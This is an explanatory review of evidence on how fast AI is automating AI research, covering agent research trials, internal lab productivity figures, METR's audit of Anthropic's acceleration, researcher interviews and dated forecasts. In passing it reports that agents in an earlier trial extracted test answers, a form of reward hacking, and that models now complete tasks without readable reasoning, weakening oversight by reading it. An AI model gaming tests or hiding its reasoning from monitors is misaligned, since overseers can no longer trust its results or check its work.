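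They did this with two papers. One was about the personas, or characters, a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data fall outside what a model for tabular data can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August study. They had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for GPUs.

The authors rejected both papers for reasons other than the engineering, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, all without human help. The one technical fault that needed a person was in the scaffold. Twelve of the study's co-authors had made predictions before seeing any results. Of the 11 who predicted whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, nine expected that they would.

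The agents made poor decisions about what to do with their results. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the detector project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small and artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

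Both agents could ask for AI-generated reviews, which identified many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents' review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

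Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they reported negative results. Agents in the April trial, by contrast, had extracted test answers. A possible reason is that the shadow evaluations had no numerical score to exploit, though the agents knew that somebody would grade their papers.

To check whether the model or scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also made no original contribution. It found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

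The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The scaffold fault forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other. The study had no human comparison, so it doesn't show what a good researcher would have achieved on the same questions in six days. The papers had such specific and serious faults that a more sympathetic grader would probably have rejected them too, but two projects can't show how often agents fail.

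The August study is still a useful comparison because it also used Opus 4.8. Its agents received a score after every attempt, so they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, with little need to judge which ideas deserved more work. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment had failed because the idea was bad or because the test was too small.

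### Ideas before and after execution

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents would have looked much better if the original authors had graded only the proposals.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured this effect on a larger scale. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language processing, 19 from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assigned each researcher a random idea from a topic the researcher preferred, without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could not substantially change the proposed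 method. Other experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind, but the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on some measures when each review counts separately, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about the quality of AI ideas in general.

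The researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them than the other researchers spent on theirs, 94 hours compared with 113, which may explain part of the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, so the size of the gap may have changed. But for most measures, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards, and the difficulty of judging ideas before testing them doesn't depend on the model. Reviewers have to guess from a proposal whether the method will work, and a language model may be better at making methods sound promising than at choosing promising methods.

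### Choosing the next step

Most research judgement consists of smaller decisions, such as what to check after a surprising result. Anthropic tested models on these decisions using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed each model only what happened before the detour and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

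Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. If the two results were independent, the 13-point rise would be about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. All the models were tested on the same moments, so the test is a reasonable way to compare them.

The test is a poor comparison between models and people, because Anthropic chose moments when the person was known to have gone wrong. A second researcher with exactly the same skill, given the same moments, would make different mistakes and would probably win well over half the time. A score of 51% could therefore come from a model with worse judgement than the researchers.

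Anthropic says that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and it ran a check on 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. There, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two figures can be combined if q is the share of all decisions that are detours:

win rate = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This reaches 50% only when q is about 0.68. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview and these moments are typical, the researchers would have to go wrong in over two-thirds of their decisions for its suggestions to beat theirs more than half the time. That seems unlikely for people who finish their projects, though many real decisions fall between a detour and a strong choice.

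The judge's verdicts are also uncertain because the judge compared the known outcome of the researcher's choice with a suggestion from the model that nobody had carried out. The AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study also looked best when they were still proposals. A fairer test would pick the moments at random, ask other researchers as well as the models for a next step, and carry out all the suggestions.

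## Laboratory records and productivity studies

AI companies also record how much their own staff use AI to make new models. These records cover real work rather than test tasks, but most count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time. A company can produce far more code without improving its models any faster. The companies supplied nearly all the evidence about their pace until November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic.

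### How much code Claude writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts the lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and the other lines include files that ordinary programs generate. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

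Google counts AI-generated code differently. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. These percentages depend so much on what each company counts that they are a poor way to compare companies.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025 in its introduction, but its detailed account has output staying constant through 2024 and beginning to rise in 2025.

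The 80% share and the eightfold increase don't fit together well. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 output (0.2 × 8 = 1.6). Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be writing 60% more code by hand. Claude's share may be higher than 80%, or automatically generated files may make up much of the rest. If Claude's share were 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 times the 2024 output, which is more plausible.

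Anthropic says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Before coding agents, longer programs usually took longer to write, so length was a rough guide to effort, but an agent can write a thousand lines as easily as a hundred. Coding activity has also grown widely outside Anthropic. GitHub, the website where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is a 14-fold increase in the weekly rate, and it's hard to believe that programmers now produce 14 times as much useful software.

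Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. An API (application programming interface) lets one program request a service from another. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make the fixes. But Anthropic had long put off this work and would not have spent four years on it, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of labour.

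Anthropic also measures how often Claude does what people ask. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one such session, an engineer asked Claude to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. It found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. The success rate is a better measure of useful work than the number of lines of code, although some of the increase may be due to people learning which tasks to give Claude.

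### Self-estimates and measured time

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definitions.

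Later estimates were much higher. In October, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates came from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

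METR had direct evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

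The trial is good evidence of how AI affected these programmers' working time, because tasks were assigned to the two groups at random. The slowdown is out of date, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. The error in their estimates is more relevant today, because a better model doesn't make it easier to guess how long a job would have taken without it. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of the same proportion would reduce the fourfold estimate at Anthropic to about 2.7, which would still be a large gain.

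METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones in 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. Tasks were also hard to time when one person ran several agents at once.

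A trial like this measures single tasks, and faster tasks don't necessarily lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Observational studies can include far more people than METR's trials and can follow the work through to a product. But programmers who take up AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so AI may not explain all of the difference between them.

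For an AI company, the equivalent of a release is an improvement that ends up in a better model. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Its staff also have many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which sorts its AI research and development into levels by how much of the work Claude does. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work. According to the Los Angeles Times, this means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

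Such a rise would be hard to explain by chance. The measure is more informative than a line count because it distinguishes work Claude led from work it helped with, and Claude may also have helped with much of the other 74%. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People could check the ratings by grading a random sample of the work without knowing which month each piece came from.

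AI's share of all work can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. If a company's researchers do 1,000 hours of work a month, and Claude then leads 350 hours of extra work that nobody had time for before, Claude leads 26% of the 1,350 hours while people do as much as they did before. How much this matters for Anthropic's 26% depends on how the index weights tasks. It also matters which tasks Claude leads, because deciding what to work on takes little of a project's time but can determine whether the rest is worth doing.

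### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI published several internal measurements in September 2026 when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. Use also varies widely between people. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using over $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 worth.

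The agents mostly write code, give technical help and monitor training runs. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of their output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so the agents can't be the only cause of the increase.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone stepped in at least once. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which works under human direction, but it means the success rate doesn't measure what agents can do alone.

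In figures OpenAI released in November, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own doubled between March and October. This supports OpenAI's reading of its chart of these success rates better than Ramez Naam's view that the chart was flat. OpenAI's staff also ask each other for help less often. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support have declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams had fewer people at their office hours, and one stopped holding them. This evidence is partly anecdotal but useful, because people have little reason to stop asking for help unless they can get answers elsewhere.

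A measure of total activity can miss an important change, as happened at OpenAI in August. The company had early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it tightened the model's security on 7 August. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class, the company's most advanced, fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose GPU use rose by 17.2% and made up for about 85% of the drop. Total GPU use therefore fell by only about 2%.

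### The pace of progress at Anthropic

To find out whether this activity speeds up progress, researchers have to measure how fast the models themselves improve. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe AI was yet speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company invited METR to examine that claim. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and Anthropic's own analyses.

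METR's main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast the index had grown before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth per year after October 2025 / growth per year before

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's result that the index is now rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

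Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty within one method.

Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, but outsiders cannot test them.

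METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the typical earlier rate were 20% higher, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more research tasks.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it, but according to 80,000 Hours they can't explain why it has lasted this long. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps people with their research and makes few contributions entirely on its own.

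On the simplest reading, AI contributed 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, or 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6). This is a little less than the headline figure, but still a large effect on an entire company's output. The evidence for the 80% is much harder to assess than the evidence for the acceleration, because Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning from the public version.

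A 1.6-fold or twofold speed-up seems small beside the 12-fold gain that staff report, but the two can be consistent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. Models improve because researchers find better methods and because companies train them with more compute. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose they used to account for 60% of progress. For total progress to double, they would have to arrive k times as fast:

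0.4 + 0.6k = 2, so k ≈ 2.7

Researchers also need compute for experiments, so working faster doesn't speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, in which case the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to increase by a factor of k², or about 7. Because each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, Cotra concludes that staff may need to be working about ten times as fast by now, though she calls this very uncertain.

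Cotra notes how close this is to the 12-fold self-reports. The match is weak confirmation because it depends on the assumed labour exponent of one-half. An exponent of two-thirds would require a factor of about 4, and an exponent of one-third would require about 19. Large individual gains are compatible with a doubling of the company's pace, but the calculation can't show that staff estimate their gains correctly.

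METR's findings have superseded Anthropic's August position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models available on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In early November, Anthropic stated in the document for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold is a doubling, and meeting it brings safety commitments into force. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

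Cotra describes Anthropic's threshold as twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR's baseline was the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate earlier, a doubling by METR's measure could still fall short of the threshold.

### Figures for an outside auditor

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic gave METR access to its data in return for the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish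 accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster, and promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks.

His reason for the redactions is plausible, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement. They matter most for the claim that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, because outsiders can't examine most of the argument for it. Outsiders can at least see how the estimate of the acceleration itself changes under different methods.

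Companies publish few of the figures that would settle the question. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that no company, from the frontier laboratories to the leading chip makers, systematically reports how much of its research is done by AI, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in its models comes from AI-generated ideas.

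An auditor could measure a company's pace of progress from the scores of every model it has trained, including unreleased and abandoned ones, on a fixed set of tests. Staff numbers and separate records of the compute used for training and for experiments would help rule out growth in staff or compute as the cause. To estimate AI's contribution, the auditor would also need a list of the changes that went into each new model, showing how much each one helped at full scale, who proposed it and who tested it, along with records of failed attempts.

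METR was still uncertain after seeing much of this kind of information. Its view of what might limit further progress changed several times as it received more detail. It found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion.

A company could get stronger evidence about causes by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how many improvements each group contributed to the next model after a few months. Staff would probably accept this more readily than working without AI, a requirement that undermined METR's second trial. The comparison would measure only the benefit of the newer model, not of AI as a whole, and with few teams it might miss all but a large effect. The company would also have to withhold its newest model from some of its own researchers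 while competing with other companies.

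## Interviews, surveys and forecasts

AI companies hold most of the records that would show how quickly AI is taking over their research, so outsiders also ask researchers and forecasters what they expect. Their answers cover questions that can't yet be tested with a benchmark, such as when an AI system will build its own successor.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. The participants were seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics (five of them PhD students), three people from other companies and two from nonprofits.

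Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automation would speed up every other capability and so make the other risks worse. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, although 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

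The 20 out of 25 can't be read as the opinion of the whole field. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers with terms like "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already took the subject seriously were more likely to be invited, and probably more likely to accept. They also looked for critics, and they don't claim that their results show a consensus. A single author identified the themes, and a language model sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

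In their abstract, Field and colleagues say that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly for their own use. In the detailed results, 20 people answered clearly. Ten of them expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Even if all six mixed answers count as internal, the total is 16, which is lower than the figure in the abstract. The main arguments for keeping systems internal were the advantage over competitors and the shortage of compute, since a chip that serves customers can't run experiments. The main argument for release was that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors.

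Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need a new idea. But one of the fullest statements of the optimistic view came from a professor, who described a huge automated search over training decisions and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Fifteen participants, drawn from both sides, distinguished having research ideas from carrying out experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought ideas were easy to produce and the main difficulty was telling good ones from bad. The later trial by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents handled the engineering well but gave up on their ideas too early, fits that view.

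### Milestones since the interviews

In the follow-up essay *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that AI systems have since passed some of the milestones his participants named. His examples are top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sakana's AI Scientist and Karpathy's training loop. Only Karpathy's loop clearly came after the interviews. One participant had already cited the Olympiad results, and Sakana's paper had passed peer review for a conference held in April 2025.

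Some of the other milestones are a better test. One company researcher assumed that the length of tasks AI can do would double about every four months. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025, that rate gives about 14 hours by April 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, was at least 16 hours.

Another company researcher said it would be a milestone if models no longer reasoned in steps that people can read. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports on an essay about this problem by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Some models can now complete complex tasks without writing out any reasoning, and OpenAI is losing confidence in monitoring models by reading their reasoning.

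A third participant wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in unfamiliar areas. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research provide some evidence of this, with Claude Opus 5 performing as well as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites these results in its August 2026 update. A PhD student predicted that within one or two years AI systems would find ways to make pre-training significantly more efficient. The deadline for that prediction is autumn 2027. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is well short of the predicted gain.

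### Why the same evidence divides people

The workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* brought together people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Toner and colleagues report that most participants expected companies to increasingly use AI in their own research. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it now. They also wanted better data on how far automation has gone. They disagreed about whether more automation would make progress speed up or level off.

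Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to four different pictures of how automation proceeds:

- AI makes research 20% more productive, then ten times, then a hundred times, because each gain helps to remove the remaining obstacles.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and progress levels off.
- Some tasks resist automation, and the pace of the whole depends on how fast people can do them.
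- People keep discovering new kinds of necessary work that AI can't do yet, so they stay central even if progress is fast.

Someone who expects slow progress might point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, but others can reply that the models only need better software tools and will soon catch up. Evidence of fast progress can be disputed too. Anthropic's finding that Claude leads 26% of its AI research looks like the start of an explosion to someone who already expects one. But Claude may have taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, in which case its share will stop rising when those run out.

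Each side can therefore explain away a surprising result as temporary. Toner and colleagues suggest evidence that could help, such as whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work after AI automates their old tasks. But they doubt that any data will settle the disagreement in advance.

Participants also disagreed about how well skill at AI research would transfer to other work. Some thought a system that could automate AI research would soon be good at almost everything. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, for each new field. Someone with the second view could therefore expect automated AI research in 2028 but think AI will take decades to master every profession.

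### What the dated forecasts predict

Forecasts of "automated AI research" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) often differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. The table compares dates from Clark's *Automating AI Research*, OpenAI's stated goal, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

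| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its own successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
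| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | The same event | Median mid-2030 |
| METR | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same event | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

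Forecast dates are mostly later for harder events. A company could stop needing programmers while people still chose every experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute's event is far more demanding, because AI would also have to outperform good lawyers, accountants and managers. The experts' median probability that this happens before 2100 was 80%. Their median date if it does was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

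Clark and Lifland still disagree somewhat. A model that can train its successor without people would presumably also make human programmers unnecessary. Clark's 60% chance of such a model by the end of 2028 should therefore imply at least a 60% chance of the AI Futures event by then, but Lifland didn't expect the chance of that event to reach 50% until mid-2030.

Clark argues that AI research is mostly engineering, in which people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it, and that AI is already good at most of these steps. One of his examples is CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce a paper's results from its code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. His probability for 2027 is lower because he thinks research also needs some creative ideas, which AI systems haven't yet produced in a major way. If no such model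 exists by the end of 2027, the chance of one appearing in 2028 is 43% by his numbers (0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43). If none appears in 2028 either, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

Few forecasters commit as clearly as Clark does, but his forecast could still be hard to settle. At one point he describes the event as a system that "could plausibly" build its successor. A frontier training run is so expensive that a company might never test whether a model can manage one alone.

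OpenAI's date of early 2028 is a goal rather than a probability estimate, and the company has changed its description of what it plans to build. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the original plan as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. In September 2026, OpenAI kept the deadline but described a researcher that works under human supervision. This change may reflect more caution about safety, but it also makes the goal easier to reach. OpenAI judged for itself that it had met its goal of a research intern, and it may do the same in 2028.

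### How the AI Futures dates depend on their inputs

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a simple way to calculate when its automated coder, the event in the table, will arrive. It starts with how much AI speeds up programmers today, u, and assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles every d months until the speedup reaches the level of an automated coder, U:

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

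Kokotajlo estimates a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. If the speedup today is only 1.2, the same formula gives May 2029. If it is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring, it gives September 2027. Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers now can therefore move the date by 20 months.

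The group also made estimates from revenue and from METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo counts this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a modest one because the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. METR had found the earlier version of the model extremely sensitive to its assumptions. Changing just the assumption about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

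The August forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically possible. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. These slowdowns could delay every event in the table even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

### Who has been too fast and who too slow

None of the events in the table has clearly happened, so the forecasters can only be judged on smaller predictions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published the most detailed set in April 2025 in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

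The scenario was therefore too fast, though not by a large factor. It predicted technology better than the world's reaction. It expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as the group knows, and its worst numerical error was to greatly overestimate public attention to AI. It predicted that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by six months, close to the measured gap of about seven. However, the group graded its own work, and it has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began.

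The AI 2027 scenario isn't quite the same as a forecast. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030, while the group's model at the time gave December 2028. He now thinks his later date was closer to the truth.

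The group then overcorrected. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. Within months, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, and both forecasters moved their median dates earlier by more than a year. The group's next update, in November 2026, was headlined "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (AI Futures Project, 2026). Updating on new evidence is reasonable, but the forecasts swung by several years within 12 months, so any single date from the group should have wide error bars.

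More cautious forecasters have often underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Most of the co-authors who made predictions for the trial by Kirgis and colleagues also underestimated how well the agents would do at engineering. Both underestimates concern work that a computer can check or that is mainly engineering, but the same trial confirmed doubts about the agents' research judgement.

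It may never be clear whether some forecasts were right. Clark repeats Ajeya Cotra's view that AI systems might handle 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026. METR's tasks are too short to test this.

### How much weight insiders deserve

Field's participants offered three explanations for why company researchers expect faster progress than academics do. One is that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join AI companies. Another is that companies answer to investors and have reasons to exaggerate. The third is that company researchers have watched their own models exceed expectations, often months before the public sees them. Several academics said their own culture rewards criticism, and one said that talk of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher derided as a crackpot.

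The AI Futures Project gives a sensible reason not to ignore insiders. If nobody at the AI companies believed that they could automate coding by 2029, that would be strong evidence against it, so the fact that some do believe it must be some evidence for it. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely insiders would be to make the same prediction if it were false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they would predict early automation if it were coming, and a 60% chance that they would predict it if it were not, because of selection and hype. Their prediction then multiplies the odds of early automation by 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%.

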